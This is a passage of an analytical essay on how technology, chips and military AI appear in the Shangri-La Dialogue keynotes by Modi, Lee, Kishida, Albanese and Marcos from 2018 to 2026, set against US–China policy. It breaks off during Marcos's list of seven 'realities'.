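# Technology in the Shangri-La Dialogue keynote addresses, 2018 to 2026

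## What is the Shangri-La keynote, and how much does it commit a government to?

The Shangri-La Dialogue is an annual defence summit held in Singapore in late May or early June. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London-based think tank, organises it at the Shangri-La Hotel with backing from Singapore's government. Defence ministers and military chiefs give speeches, take questions in public and hold private talks. A national leader gives the keynote address on the opening evening, before the ministers speak. Seven leaders did so between 2018 and 2026, and how much they said about technology varied widely.

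John Chipman, who led the IISS for thirty years, created the Dialogue. In The Strategist's *The Shangri-La dialogues* (2023), he recalled suggesting a defence ministers' meeting in the late 1990s to Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, who told him to "give it a go". The first Dialogue was held in 2002. Because a think tank still convenes it, ministers do not have to agree on a statement, and they can quarrel on stage without breaching the etiquette of an intergovernmental body. Singapore Policy Journal's *The Shangri-La Dialogue* makes the same point by contrasting it with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose meetings work by consensus.

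The 2024 meeting had 581 delegates, including 32 government ministers and 25 chiefs of defence, and more than 300 journalists attended (IISS, 2024). Officials and officers made up over half of the delegates. The IISS reserves speaking roles for government representatives, but analysts, business figures and reporters also attend and may ask questions. Year-on-year comparisons of attendance are unreliable because the counts disagree. For 2025, Singapore's defence ministry announced in *Singapore To Host 22nd Shangri-La Dialogue* (MINDEF, 2025) that it expected 47 countries and 40 "ministerial-level" delegates, while Asia New Zealand Foundation's *You can sit by the fire in your Shangri-La summit* gave 54 delegations and 28 ministers.

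Over the two days after the keynote, defence ministers speak in plenary sessions, each with a set theme. By 2023, according to The Strategist, the US defence secretary opened Saturday and China's minister opened Sunday, each in a session alone, while the other ministers spoke three to a session. Smaller special sessions cover narrower subjects, and some visiting leaders give a "special address", which is separate from the keynote. The ministry's yearly announcements name a topic for the Singaporean minister's plenary speech but not for the keynote. A keynote speaker is probably freer to choose a subject than a minister on a themed panel, which makes the choice somewhat more informative.

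### The seven speakers

| Date of keynote | Edition | Speaker | Office | Political setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2018 | 17th | Narendra Modi | Prime Minister of India | North Korea crisis and the US role in Asia on the agenda |
| 31 May 2019 | 18th | Lee Hsien Loong | Prime Minister of Singapore | US–China rivalry hardening; China's defence minister attends for the first time since 2011 |
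| 10 June 2022 | 19th | Fumio Kishida | Prime Minister of Japan | Russia's invasion of Ukraine; first Dialogue since the pandemic |
| 2 June 2023 | 20th | Anthony Albanese | Prime Minister of Australia | US and Chinese defence ministers both present, without substantive talks |
| 31 May 2024 | 21st | Ferdinand Marcos Jr. | President of the Philippines | Philippine–Chinese tension at Second Thomas Shoal; wars in Ukraine and Gaza |
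| 30 May 2025 | 22nd | Emmanuel Macron | President of France | US–China rivalry and European security; China's defence minister absent |
| 29 May 2026 | 23rd | Tô Lâm | General Secretary of the Communist Party and President of Vietnam | War in Iran; recent Trump–Xi summit; tension over Taiwan |

The IISS cancelled the 2020 and 2021 meetings because of the pandemic. It called off the second only two weeks before its date, a decision MINDEF supported in its *Statement on Cancellation of Shangri-La Dialogue 2021* (2021). The seven speeches are therefore consecutive keynotes, although three years separate Lee's from Kishida's.

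The setting for the keynotes changed a good deal. In 2018 the programme still included plenaries on terrorism and North Korea, according to VietNamNet. The Diplomat (2019) described Sino-American rivalry as underlying every item on the next year's agenda. By 2026 a distant war was also a concern. *Global tensions set to stalk Singapore's flagship defence summit* (Kok and Torode, 2026) reported that Iran had effectively shut the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas shipments.

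The choice of keynote speaker is also political. Modi was the first Indian prime minister to attend, Marcos was the first Philippine leader to give the keynote, and Macron was the first European to give it. Lee was the host, and MINDEF's *Singapore to Host 18th Shangri-La Dialogue* (2019) linked his speech to Singapore's bicentennial.

The speakers also held different offices, which affects what each could promise. Modi, Lee, Kishida and Albanese were heads of government, and Marcos heads both state and government. Macron spoke as a head of state. France's prime minister leads the government, although the president commands the armed forces. Tô Lâm spoke as head of state and party leader, and Vietnam has a separate prime minister. He has more power than his formal title suggests, and Kok and Torode called him the most powerful Vietnamese leader in decades.

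### What a keynote can commit a government to

The Friday evening keynote lets a leader signal policy, announce national programmes and raise a subject with ministers who will spend the next two days together. It also exposes the leader to questions from people outside his government. The speech cannot bind anyone else, and its proposals have no formal standing, because no vote follows and the Dialogue issues no communiqué.

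Marcos's appearance in 2024 shows that a keynote speaker can state his own government's policy but not an ally's, even on a treaty between the two countries. A *Financial Times* journalist asked him whether a Filipino sailor's death from Chinese coastguard water cannon would cross a red line. Marcos answered that a death caused by a wilful act would almost certainly do so, and added that the country's treaty partners held the same standard. The next morning a questioner asked Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, whether such a death would trigger American obligations under the two countries' 1951 defence treaty. According to IISS, Austin declined to answer.

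Ministers reach agreements at the Dialogue in side meetings. In 2026, seventeen countries launched voluntary principles for protecting undersea cables and similar infrastructure, and the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States announced a joint project on uncrewed undersea vehicles. Mothership's *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026) treats such meetings as the real use of the event.

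Some speakers have been impatient with the format. Tô Lâm warned in his keynote that the Dialogue should not become a place for merely "restating positions" (Walsh and Abbugao, *China leaders skip Asia defense summit headlined by US*, 2026). A day later Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, asked for "less Shangri-La" and more ships and submarines. *The 2019 Shangri La Dialogue* (2019), published by the American think tank FPRI, had already argued that the summit draws more attention for grievances than for solutions.

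The degree of commitment varies from sentence to sentence and can be judged by whose action each one describes. When a leader says that his own ministries will fund a programme by a certain year, the claim can be checked and he has something to lose by backing out. When he promises to support a rule under negotiation elsewhere, he commits his diplomats to work for it but doesn't commit anyone to a result. An appeal to Washington and Beijing to show restraint commits his government to very little.

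### How to read the record

A keynote leaves three kinds of record. The prepared text contains what the government cleared in advance. The transcript records the speech as delivered, with any additions and cuts. The leader's answers to questions are less prepared, so they can be both franker and less exact than the speech.

In his prepared remarks, Marcos referred only obliquely to Second Thomas Shoal, a reef where Philippine and Chinese vessels confront each other, but he spoke about it directly when delegates pressed him. His most quoted line, about an "act of war", came from an answer, and summaries have made it stronger. In the introduction to the IISS report, the death of a Filipino "could be considered" an act of war; in the chapter on the keynote, it is "very, very close" to one. Anyone citing the remark as Philippine doctrine should know that it was a reply to a journalist and which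 version they are quoting.

A subject's absence from a keynote is harder to interpret than its inclusion, because a leader may skip it for lack of time, because a minister will cover it the next day, or to avoid offending someone in the hall. The Dialogue held its first special session on artificial intelligence (AI) and cyberwarfare in 2018, according to Shephard's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*, so the subject was on the programme that year whatever Modi said about it in his keynote. In 2026 Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, said in a plenary speech that no government wants an uncontrollable AI-enabled weapon (MINDEF, 2026).

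An omission from a speech is evidence of what a leader wanted to stress to this audience, but only weak evidence of budgets or plans at home. Hegseth's 2026 speech is the best example. Mothership reported that AI came up in almost every session that year except his. Yet at a special session of the same Dialogue, a Chinese general, Meng Xiangqing, said that the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of the Iran war. If Meng was right, the Pentagon had plenty of interest in military AI and Hegseth simply did not discuss it.

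### The United States, China and the sponsors

Most keynotes are written with the United States and China in mind, but the two are not equally represented at the Dialogue. The United States routinely sends its defence secretary, though in 2019 Patrick Shanahan came as acting secretary. In a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026), the veteran Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan said that the Dialogue was always primarily about anchoring the United States in Southeast Asia and that a Chinese minister would be "nice but not essential".

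China distrusted the forum's British origins and raised its level of attendance slowly. It sent its first high-level delegation in 2007 and its defence minister in 2011, but did not send a minister again until 2019. Ministers also attended from 2022 to 2024. Bloomberg's *China Defense Minister Skips Singapore Forum Attended by Hegseth* (2025) reported that Dong Jun stayed away in 2025 and a delegation from the army's National Defense University took his place. He stayed away again in 2026, when Meng led a group of military scholars, and the IISS programme had no Chinese ministerial speech in either year. China's defence minister was therefore not in Singapore for Macron's keynote in 2025 or Tô Lâm's in 2026, though Chinese delegates asked questions throughout the 2026 meeting and sat on two special-session panels.

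Observers can only guess why Dong stayed away. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, suspects that Beijing wanted to avoid hard questions, such as ones about corruption purges in its army. Hou Yichao, who reported on the 2026 meeting and wrote a commentary on it for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, suggests that a public clash might have spoiled the goodwill from the Trump–Xi summit a few weeks earlier. Hou gives more weight to what happened in 2024, when the chair repeatedly interrupted Dong's long answer on Taiwan and the footage spread on Chinese social media. Benjamin Ho, in another RSIS commentary, adds that Beijing prefers its own Xiangshan Forum, where it sets the agenda. These explanations are compatible, but none is based on a Chinese official's account.

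Companies that sell military technology, including AI, help pay for the event at which leaders give these keynotes. The lead sponsors in 2024 included established arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems and Saab, and the IISS listed Palantir, Google, Amazon Web Services and Anduril in lower tiers. Palantir sells data-analysis and AI software to armed forces, and Anduril makes autonomous weapons. Mothership reported Palantir as a sponsor again in 2025 and Helsing, a German military AI firm, in 2026. The IISS describes itself as independent and says it alone decides what it does. Nothing in the IISS or Mothership accounts suggests that a sponsor shaped a keynote, which a leader's own staff would normally write.

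### Terms

- *Great-power competition*: rivalry for influence and military advantage between the strongest states, here mainly the United States and China.
- *Guardrails*: agreed practices, such as open lines of communication, meant to keep rivalry from turning into war.
- *Indo-Pacific*: the Indian and Pacific Oceans and their coastal states, treated as one strategic region.
- *ASEAN centrality*: the principle that ASEAN should lead the region's security diplomacy.
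- *Strategic autonomy*: a state's ability to make its own security and economic choices without depending on one great power.
- *Economic security*: protection of supply chains, key technologies and infrastructure as a matter of national security.
- *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*: weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.
- *AUKUS*: the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, covering nuclear-powered submarines and advanced military technology.

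Speakers use "guardrails" more loosely than the definition allows. In 2025, for example, Chan counted a general commitment to resolving disputes peacefully as a guardrail, according to SG101's *Defence Minister at the 22nd Shangri La Dialogue 2025* (2025).

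## Did Modi and Lee see technology as a cause of great-power rivalry?

Modi barely connected technology with great-power rivalry. Lee did connect them, but he attributed the rivalry to distrust between Washington and Beijing. He described technology as one of the things they quarrelled over and a field into which the distrust would spread. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because the US government had moved against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, in the two weeks or so before Lee spoke.

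### Modi's seven points

Modi (2018), in *Keynote Address at Shangri La Dialogue 2018*, called the Indo-Pacific "a natural region" and set out India's view of it in seven parts:

1. The region should be free, open and inclusive, with room for outsiders who have a stake in it.
2. Southeast Asia is at its centre, and ASEAN will stay central to its future.
3. Its countries should work out common rules through dialogue, with the consent of all.
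4. Everyone should have equal access under international law to shared sea and air space.
5. Trade should be open and stable.
6. New infrastructure links should respect sovereignty and not load countries with "impossible debt burden".
7. All of this depends on not returning to "the age of great power rivalries".

In his seventh point, Modi called competition normal but said that contests must not become conflicts. He said the responsibility lay with "both existing and rising powers", meaning the United States and China, and added that India's friendships were "not alliances of containment".

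None of the seven points is about technology. Modi mentioned it briefly three times elsewhere in the speech. He listed "daily disruption in technology" among the reasons peace was uncertain, along with shifts in global power and changes in the world economy, but did not say which technology he meant or what it disrupted. He later included cyber threats, terrorism and nuclear proliferation among the problems that countries could deal with if they worked together. Near the end he promised that India would help keep cyberspace "free from disruption and conflict". He did not mention AI, and he noted rising military spending without naming a weapon. In the passage on cyber threats, he treated rivalry as an obstacle to solving a technological problem, and he never suggested that technology might be contributing to the rivalry.

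Modi was not alone in this in 2018. In *Reflections from the 17th Shangri-La Dialogue*, Jeanette Kwek of Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, who attended the meeting, called new technology the most obvious gap in the discussion (Kwek 2018). Delegates filled a special session on it, but no main plenary discussed it in depth.

The complaint that Modi was evasive is more about China than technology. Ian Hall, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observed that Modi criticised no state by name and never mentioned the Quad, the grouping of India, Australia, Japan and the United States that Beijing regards as anti-Chinese. Hall doubted that the speech would calm Chinese suspicions or please Canberra and Tokyo. He also claimed that Modi barely mentioned the major powers. That is a little unfair, because Modi gave several sentences each to Russia, the United States and China,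 nearly all of them warm.

Hall also defended the speech. Modi was addressing Southeast Asian governments that want to keep their freedom of choice, and his emphasis on sovereignty and consent suited them. The remark about debt also reads like a criticism of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme that every delegate could recognise. But it is hard to discuss which countries are worried about whose technology without naming any, so Modi's tact may partly explain his silence on the subject.

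### Lee's argument

Lee (2019), in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the IISS Shangri-La Dialogue 2019*, started from China's size. Its share of world merchandise trade had risen from 4 per cent when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 to 11.8 per cent by the time he spoke. Lee thought this obliged both China and other countries to change. China should accept the end of trade concessions it had won when it was much weaker, use its military strength with restraint and settle its maritime disputes by law. Other countries should accept that China would keep growing and that it was "neither possible nor wise" for them to prevent it.

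Lee then applied this to technology. He said China's legitimate ambitions included developing its own advanced technologies, such as communications and AI. The world also needed new rules on trade and intellectual property, cybersecurity and social media. China would expect a say in writing them because it saw the existing rules as made without it, and Lee found that "entirely reasonable". If China could not play a proper part in the existing global institutions, it would build its own. Lee's list of subjects for new rules omits weapons, which is a notable gap in a speech to defence ministers, especially as he mentioned military technology elsewhere.

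Lee was sure that negotiators could settle the trade dispute if both governments treated it on its merits. But he argued that if either side used trade rules to keep the other down, or believed the other was doing so, the dispute would not be settled and the damage would spread to investment, technology and contacts between people. Each government would see every move by the other as a challenge and respond to it. His warning covered real attempts to hold a rival back as well as mistaken beliefs about them, so he was not claiming that the whole problem was a misunderstanding.

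Lee said 5G (fifth-generation mobile networks) and cyber-espionage were already straining relations between the United States and China. He also said both American parties believed that China had overtaken the United States in AI and some military technology, or soon would, "through underhand means". He neither endorsed nor disputed the charge. He estimated that China might be level or ahead in some fields but would need many years to equal the United States overall.

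Lee said the "fundamental problem" was "a mutual lack of strategic trust". He therefore proposed a political remedy, in which leaders in Washington and Beijing should reach an accommodation and persuade their publics to accept it, while small states agreed common positions on trade, security and technology. He did not propose anything like the guardrails that Albanese called for in 2023. However, the American and Chinese defence ministers met that day and agreed to improve communication between their armed forces, according to the news report *Singapore says global rules could change with China’s rise*.

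### The American measures of May 2019

Lee was partly describing recent events. Earlier that month, an eleventh round of trade talks had ended without agreement, and both countries had raised tariffs. On 15 May, the executive order *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Trump, 2019) declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in communications technology. It let the commerce secretary block deals in the United States for equipment or services from suppliers under a foreign adversary's control if the deals posed an undue risk of sabotage or an unacceptable risk to national security. The order named no country or company. Lee said it "stopped just short" of naming a country but left Washington's intentions quite clear.

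The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security targeted Huawei by name in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). From 16 May, anyone supplying Huawei or 68 of its affiliates with items covered by US export rules needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default. One of the affiliates was in Singapore. Trump's order restricted what Americans could buy from such companies, whereas the listing restricted what Huawei could obtain from American suppliers, including parts for its own products. The bureau justified the listing with an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran. It did not cite spying through 5G networks, the argument Asian governments were hearing from the United States.

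### Lee's answer on Huawei and 5G

Lee did not name Huawei in the speech. It came up in the question session, when Shawn Ho, a researcher at RSIS, asked whether Lee shared the view of Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, as recorded in RSIS's *Singapore Needs Secure 5G network, But Every System Will Have Vulnerabilities* (2019). Mahathir had said the day before that Malaysia would use Huawei's technology as much as it could. He acknowledged that there might be some spying but asked, "what is there to spy in Malaysia?" Lee replied that Singapore was even smaller than Malaysia and had not yet chosen its equipment or suppliers, according to The Borneo Post's *Lee US China relations to impact international environment for decades to come* (2019).

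Lim Min Zhang gave a fuller account of the answer in The Straits Times, which ran it alongside Pathak's *China, US must avert conflict or fallout will be damaging* (2019). Lee said that it was "quite unrealistic" to expect complete security from any telecoms system, whoever sold it, and that Singapore would also weigh cost, performance, reliability and the value of having more than one supplier. He considered trust the more basic issue. If one country suspects another's network equipment, he said, the other will suspect its equipment in return, and the suspicion will spread to chips, software and firmware until it covers everything the two buy from each other and "you are in your world and I am in my world".

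In his speech, Lee had described distrust spreading from trade into technology. In his answer he went further and described it spreading through technology itself, one component at a time, with no tariff dispute needed to start it. He hoped for rules that would let governments name and shame those who misbehave online, but he admitted that anonymity made this hard.

Lee's point that all systems can have flaws does not mean that all suppliers are equally risky. RSIS's *Managing 5G Risk in Southeast Asia* (2019), published three weeks before the Dialogue, advised governments to assess whether the laws and institutions in a supplier's home country would stop the government there from accessing the data. Patrick Shanahan, the acting US defence secretary, raised the same concern the morning after Lee's speech. Defense News reported that he called Huawei too close to the Chinese state and an unacceptable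 security risk for his department.

Singapore's choice of 5G suppliers fitted Lee's criteria fairly well. RSIS's *5G and Techno Nationalism Choosing Sides* recounts that in June 2020 the two nationwide networks went to operators that had picked Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, while a smaller operator chose Huawei for localised networks. In Bloomberg's *No vendors were excluded in 5G rollout*, the communications minister, S. Iswaran, denied that the government had excluded any supplier. These accounts don't show how much security worries influenced the operators.

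### Did Lee lean towards China?

Chinese officers at the 2019 meeting were unusually cheerful. A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral credited Lee with setting the tone by asking the United States to accommodate China's rise and "downplaying the threat posed by Huawei". Richard McGregor, a former *Financial Times* bureau chief in Beijing and Washington, found that many of the Americans there thought Lee had unfairly singled out their country. McGregor was at first struck by how critical of China Lee was, but moved towards the American view after rereading the speech. He decided he had been reacting to the novelty of hearing an Asian leader criticise Beijing in public at all.

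The charge that Lee was easier on China than on the United States is weak for the speech as a whole. He told China to give up trade privileges and to stop using or threatening force over maritime claims, and he reported at length that American companies felt cheated in the Chinese market. The charge is stronger on technology. Lee called China's ambitions legitimate and discussed a specific American order but no specific Chinese act. He included cyber-espionage in his list of strains without saying who was responsible, and he presented the accusation that China used underhand means only as something Americans believed.

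Lee's defence was that Singapore had to act in its own interest. He pointed out in the speech that China was the largest trading partner of Singapore and of every US ally in Asia. A week later, Ng (2019) reported in *Singapore will not be seen as a stooge of US or China* that Lee had argued that a small country which follows its own interests has some chance of staying friends with both. McGregor found that liberal scholars in Beijing, who were generally critical of Xi Jinping, were happiest with the speech. Their reaction is evidence against the idea that Lee had simply taken China's side.

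### What happened next

Lee claimed that distrust would spread from trade to technology and investment, and that nobody could stop China's growth. Both claims can be checked against later events.

Distrust did spread, despite a trade deal. The United States and China signed a first-phase agreement in January 2020, and later that month The Edge Singapore published an interview in which Lee discussed the terms for a second. But the restrictions on Huawei stayed. In August 2020 Washington began recruiting countries and telecoms companies to its Clean Network, which was meant to keep suppliers it did not trust, chiefly Chinese ones, out of their systems. That November Trump barred Americans from investing in companies that the US government linked to China's armed forces, and Joe Biden widened the ban in 2021. In October 2022 Biden's administration restricted the supply of advanced chips to China.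 Lee called that step "a very serious one" and warned that it could lead to a "less stable world", according to Bloomberg's *PM Lee warns US chip curbs can have 'wide ramifications'*. Washington tightened the controls in 2023, but in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful AI chips, to approved Chinese buyers.

These events support Lee's forecast more than his explanation. Two presidents from opposing parties kept adding restrictions, which suggests that the United States had settled on limiting China's access to certain technologies. If so, more trust would not have helped much, because Beijing's suspicion was partly correct.

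On the second claim, Chinese developers had the world's best openly downloadable AI models by late 2026, though these were some months behind the strongest American models. Four years of chip controls had not stopped Chinese AI. It is much harder to judge whether they slowed it, since nobody knows how Chinese laboratories would have done with free access to American chips. A government that wanted only to stay ahead could count a lead of some months as a success. So Lee was right that prevention was not possible, at least by these means, but the evidence doesn't settle whether trying was unwise. That depends on how much a short lead is worth and how much hostility the controls caused.

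Lee's hope that Washington and Beijing would update the global system together has fared worse. In *SM Lee Hsien Loong at the Chatham House Dialogue (Oct 2025)* (Lee, 2025), he judged that the American-led order had "come a long way towards unravelling". India and Singapore have since joined Pax Silica, an American initiative of December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on China for them. Pax Silica is much less than an alliance, but joining it brings both countries closer to choosing a side on technology than Modi or Lee had wanted.

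## What did Kishida, Albanese and Marcos propose between 2022 and 2024?

Kishida offered Asian governments money, training and equipment, and mentioned AI once, as a tool for policing the sea. Albanese wanted the United States and China to keep talking and did not mention AI. Marcos asked for the region to have a say in talks on autonomous weapons. By late 2026, Japan had adopted the main policies Kishida announced, and American and Chinese officers were meeting again. The talks on autonomous weapons had not become treaty negotiations.

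### Kishida's offer

Kishida (2022) gave his *Keynote Address* less than four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and warned that "Ukraine today may be East Asia tomorrow". His "Kishida Vision for Peace" had five pillars: the rules-based order, defence, nuclear disarmament, reform of the United Nations, and economic security. Technology comes up under the rules-based order, defence and economic security.

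Under the first pillar, Kishida said that Japan had been improving its maritime security with satellites, AI and drones, and would share its experience with other countries. He did not say how Japan used AI, but coastguards typically use it to pick out suspicious vessels in satellite images and tracking data.

Kishida then said that over three years Japan would help at least 20 countries strengthen maritime law enforcement, train at least 800 maritime security personnel, and provide at least about US$2 billion in aid, including patrol vessels and transport infrastructure. None of this money was specifically for AI. Other governments could hold Japan to its commitments on boats and training, but the sentence on AI mostly described what Japan was already doing.

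Under the defence pillar, Kishida announced talks with Singapore on an agreement to transfer defence equipment and technology. He also said he would not rule out "counterstrike capabilities", meaning weapons that could hit missile sites on an enemy's territory.

Kishida made the case for economic security by pointing to the pandemic, which had exposed weak points in global supply chains, and the war in Ukraine, which had made the need for a more resilient economy clearer. He added that some governments used economic pressure to impose their claims, and that cyber security and digitalisation were increasingly important to national security. Japan's parliament had passed an economic security law the month before his speech. It lets the government support supplies of critical goods, screen equipment in essential infrastructure, fund sensitive research and keep some patents secret. Kishida argued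 that Japan could not achieve economic security alone and called for cooperation through groups such as the G7. He also promised to support more than 100 supply-chain projects over five years.

Kishida never mentioned semiconductors, though the United States imposed its chip controls four months later. Lee had feared that distrust would split technology into separate systems. Kishida treated some of that danger as already real and wanted friendly countries to be less exposed to it.

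Sun (2022), a researcher at a think tank under China's foreign ministry, attacked the speech in a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, calling its vision a military build-up with peaceful packaging. Sun also charged that Japan was using maritime aid to find new markets for its arms industry, and that Japan's restrictions on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea were the kind of economic pressure Kishida condemned.

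Kishida's speech counts partly against the first charge. He presented the aid as help for law enforcement, and he promised that Japan's defence plans would stay within its constitution and that he would explain them openly. But coastguards are involved in many of the confrontations in the South China Sea, so policing and defence are hard to separate there. In 2023 Japan also created a programme of grants to friendly armed forces, through which it gave the Philippines coastal radars. This supports Sun's view of where the aid was heading, though not the claim about a commercial motive.

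Kishida's speech does not answer the second charge. Tokyo had defended its 2019 curbs on exports to South Korea as ordinary export control, while Seoul saw them as retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour. Kishida condemned only "unjustifiable" pressure, which lets each government decide whether its own pressure is justified. Japan lifted the curbs in March 2023. That July it restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment, broadly in line with American policy towards China.

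Kishida kept several promises that specified a document and a date. In December 2022 his government adopted a new National Security Strategy that included counterstrike weapons, along with a plan to spend about 43 trillion yen on defence over five years. He published his promised Indo-Pacific plan in March 2023, and Japan concluded the equipment agreement with Singapore that year. His aid pledges are harder to judge because he gave no baseline, so even a full count of boats and trainees would not show how much was new. The deadline for the supply-chain projects is mid-2027.

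### Albanese's guardrails

China had just refused an American request for a meeting in Singapore between Lloyd Austin and Li Shangfu, China's defence minister. The Conversation reported that Austin had not spoken to Li since Li took office in March, although he had met Li's predecessor at the previous year's Dialogue.

In *IISS Shangri-La Dialogue*, Albanese called "guardrails" the word of the moment. He said that, as a former infrastructure minister, he thought of the barriers beside major roads. He defined guardrails as "simple, practical structures to prevent a worst-case scenario" and denied that they were meant to contain any country or hold back its progress.

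Dialogue was the precondition, and Albanese also called it the first guardrail. He wanted decision-makers to be able to phone the other side and ask what it was doing. If they can't, each government guesses at the other's motives, assumes the worst, and may act on that guess irreversibly. Governments can take each other's calls without the trust that Lee had found missing. In 2026, Tô Lâm made a similar appeal for dialogue that reduces risk.

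Albanese thought the region needed rules as well as guardrails. He wanted the rules to be fair and to be seen as fair, to protect the sovereignty of small states as well as large ones, and to be flexible enough for surprises such as a pandemic. He said the whole region would become less stable if one nation thought itself too big for the rules.

But China had just refused the precondition, and Albanese gave it little new reason to accept. Chinese officials and scholars have often objected that guardrails make it safer for American ships and aircraft to keep operating near China. The day after the keynote, a Chinese warship cut about 150 yards in front of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Either side could cite the incident, whether to argue for a hotline or to argue that the destroyer should stay away.

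### Did Albanese echo Washington?

In *Australia's Albanese sounded the wrong note with his US-friendly tone*, Guppy, a former board member of the Australia China Business Council, argued that Albanese was too friendly to the United States and asked for no change in its behaviour. Albanese could, for example, have urged Washington to lift the sanctions it imposed on Li in 2018, which might have made a meeting with Austin possible. Guppy also rejected the claim that nobody was obstructing China. The United States had restricted Huawei and passed the Chips Act, and American officials had said such measures were meant to keep the country ahead in fields such as AI.

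Albanese's speech partly answers this criticism. He credited China's growth with benefiting the whole region, called for fewer barriers to trade between Australia and China, and warned against leaving peace to the great powers. He was also describing guardrails such as a hotline, which does not contain any country, rather than American policy as a whole. Guppy acknowledged that ASEAN members also wanted open lines of communication.

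Guppy is more convincing on technology. Albanese said guardrails were not containment, but he did not mention the chip controls, which were the best evidence for China's complaint. Even The Strategist's favourable *Albanese calls for Indo-Pacific jaw-jaw and guardrails* (2023) described him as embracing an American effort. A listener in Beijing could reasonably have asked whether he thought the controls were fair.

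### AUKUS and the missing subject of AI

Albanese mentioned technology three times in his speech, each time in passing. He listed new technologies among the things people had wrongly expected to make the world more stable after the Cold War, referred to Australia's investment in "new capability and technology", and recalled an earlier prime minister's warning about cybercrime. In *Q&A*, Albanese (2023) took one question, about Australia's strategic identity.

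Albanese's main example of new military capability was the nuclear-powered submarines that Australia is to acquire through AUKUS, which he called the biggest leap in defence capability in the country's history. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, and he stressed that Australia would keep its non-proliferation commitments and work with the International Atomic Energy Agency. His government had made more than 60 phone calls to explain the plan to other countries. Guppy replied that the purchase still went against ASEAN's wish to reduce the potential for conflict. Albanese answered that the build-up was meant to prevent a war by making the consequences of starting one too severe.

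Albanese did not mention the second part of AUKUS, which covers AI and autonomy, quantum technology, cyber and hypersonic weapons. The three partners had tested AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles together in England in April 2023 and had announced the trial a week before he spoke. His silence therefore did not reflect a lack of Australian interest. Australia's defence chief, General Angus Campbell, discussed emerging technology at the same Dialogue. According to The Strategist, he wanted to back successful projects and drop failing ones quickly.

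It is too early to say whether the submarines will deter anyone. Under the AUKUS plan of March 2023, the United States is to sell Australia at least three from the early 2030s, and Britain and Australia will then build a new class. The Pentagon reviewed the arrangement in 2025, and Trump endorsed it that October. The partners' 2026 project on uncrewed undersea vehicles falls under the part of AUKUS that Albanese did not mention in his keynote.

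### Did the military channels reopen, and do they cover AI?

China and the United States did reopen their military channels. China had cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to resume high-level military communication in November 2023, five months after Albanese's speech. Austin met Li's successor, Dong Jun, in Singapore on the day of Marcos's keynote. Dong was not under American sanctions, which gives Guppy's advice some support, although Biden and Xi had already agreed to resume communication by then.

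Contacts have continued under Trump. Pete Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026 and talked to Dong at a banquet, but apparently had no separate meeting with him, according to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS thought this was probably because the United States does not want to treat China's defence minister as the defence secretary's equal. On 2 and 3 November, the Chinese and US armed forces held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention. The Chinese defence ministry said one purpose was to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation", in a statement published in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). That is close to what Albanese had asked for, but the statement does not mention AI.

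The United States and China have mostly dealt with AI outside the Shangri-La Dialogue. Lonergan (2026) traces the steps they have taken in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That statement covers the decision to launch but not AI that sorts radar warnings or intelligence, even though a president might rely on the AI's output when deciding.

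In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In its account, the US also promised a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. China said in its account that AI must stay under human control.

A few days earlier, American and Chinese security experts had explained why such a channel might matter in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, one government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Albanese made the same argument for the telephone, but with AI, the government that answers may not know what its own system has done.

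Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The measures have no enforcement or verification and do not limit either country's AI. By that standard, they are guardrails in Albanese's sense but leave out the wider rules he said were also necessary.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave two versions of what they had agreed about military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said in one that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and in the other that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second is much weaker, since it could allow a drone to choose a single target on its own. Both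 versions come from the American side, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

### Marcos's seven realities

Marcos (2024), in *Keynote Address and Q&A at IISS Shangri-La Dialogue*, gave technology a place of its own in his description of the region. He listed seven "realities":

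1. Many nations will decide the region's future, though attacks on international norms are weakening their ability to do so.
2. Rivalry between the United States and China narrows other states' choices and makes existing disputes worse.
3. The region looks to ASEAN to hold the centre, but ASEAN's unity is under strain.
4. Global institutions need countries that can build bridges between rivals.
5. Developing countries need access to the high seas, outer space and the peaceful uses of science and technology.
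6. Climate change threatens everyone.
7. Advanced technologies will solve many old problems but are powerful enough to disrupt political and social orders.

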